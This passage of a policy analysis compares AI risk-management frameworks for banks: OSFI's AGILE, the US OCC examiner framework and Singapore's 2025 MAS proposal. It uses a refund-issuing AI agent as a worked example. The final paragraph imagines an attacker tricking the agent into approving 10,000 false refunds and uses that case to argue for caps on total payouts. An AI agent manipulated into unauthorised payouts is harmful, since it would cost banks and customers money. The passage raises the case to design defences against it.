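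### American and Singaporean alternatives

Two foreign frameworks show how OSFI could make its advice easier to examine. The US framework, from the OCC, is for the examiners who visit banks. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an October 2026 executive order. Its sixteen components fall under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Assurance covers evidence that a bank's controls still work.

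The OCC's language is mostly permissive. It says controls "could" increase with the consequences of an agent's failure, and it presents its method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers as illustrative. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. For example, an AI lending error remains a credit risk, and the bank should manage it as one. The OCC expects to update the framework regularly. It prepared the document with the help of AI, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved it.

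The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. Financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. Uses with higher ratings would need stricter controls. The proposal covered generative AI and AI agents and gave institutions 12 months to adjust after the final version. The authority's guidelines are not legally binding, but how well an institution follows them can affect the regulator's assessment of its risk.

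| | AGILE | OCC framework | Singapore's 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Firms, industry and governments | Bank examiners | Financial institutions |
| Legal force | None | Guides examiners' judgement | Not law, but affects supervision |
| AI agents | Separate identities and rules on human approval | Controls depend on consequences and delegated authority | Covered along with other AI |
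| Risk tiers | None | Illustrative, based on consequences, delegated authority and human oversight | Ratings for impact, complexity and reliance |
| What a supervisor could check | Few specific items | Evidence that controls work | The inventory, the ratings and the controls that follow |

Suppose a bank introduces an agent that refunds disputed card charges of up to $500 without human approval. Under AGILE, the bank should decide where the agent needs approval and give it a digital identity. An OCC examiner would look at what could go wrong and how much authority the bank had delegated. In Singapore, the bank would add the agent to its inventory and rate its risk. A supervisor could later compare that rating with the controls.

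In all three cases, the bank would choose the $500 limit itself. A limit on each refund may also be the wrong kind, because if an attacker tricked the agent into approving 10,000 false refunds overnight, the bank could lose $5 million without any refund exceeding $500. A useful minimum standard would cap the total an agent can pay out before a person has to check.
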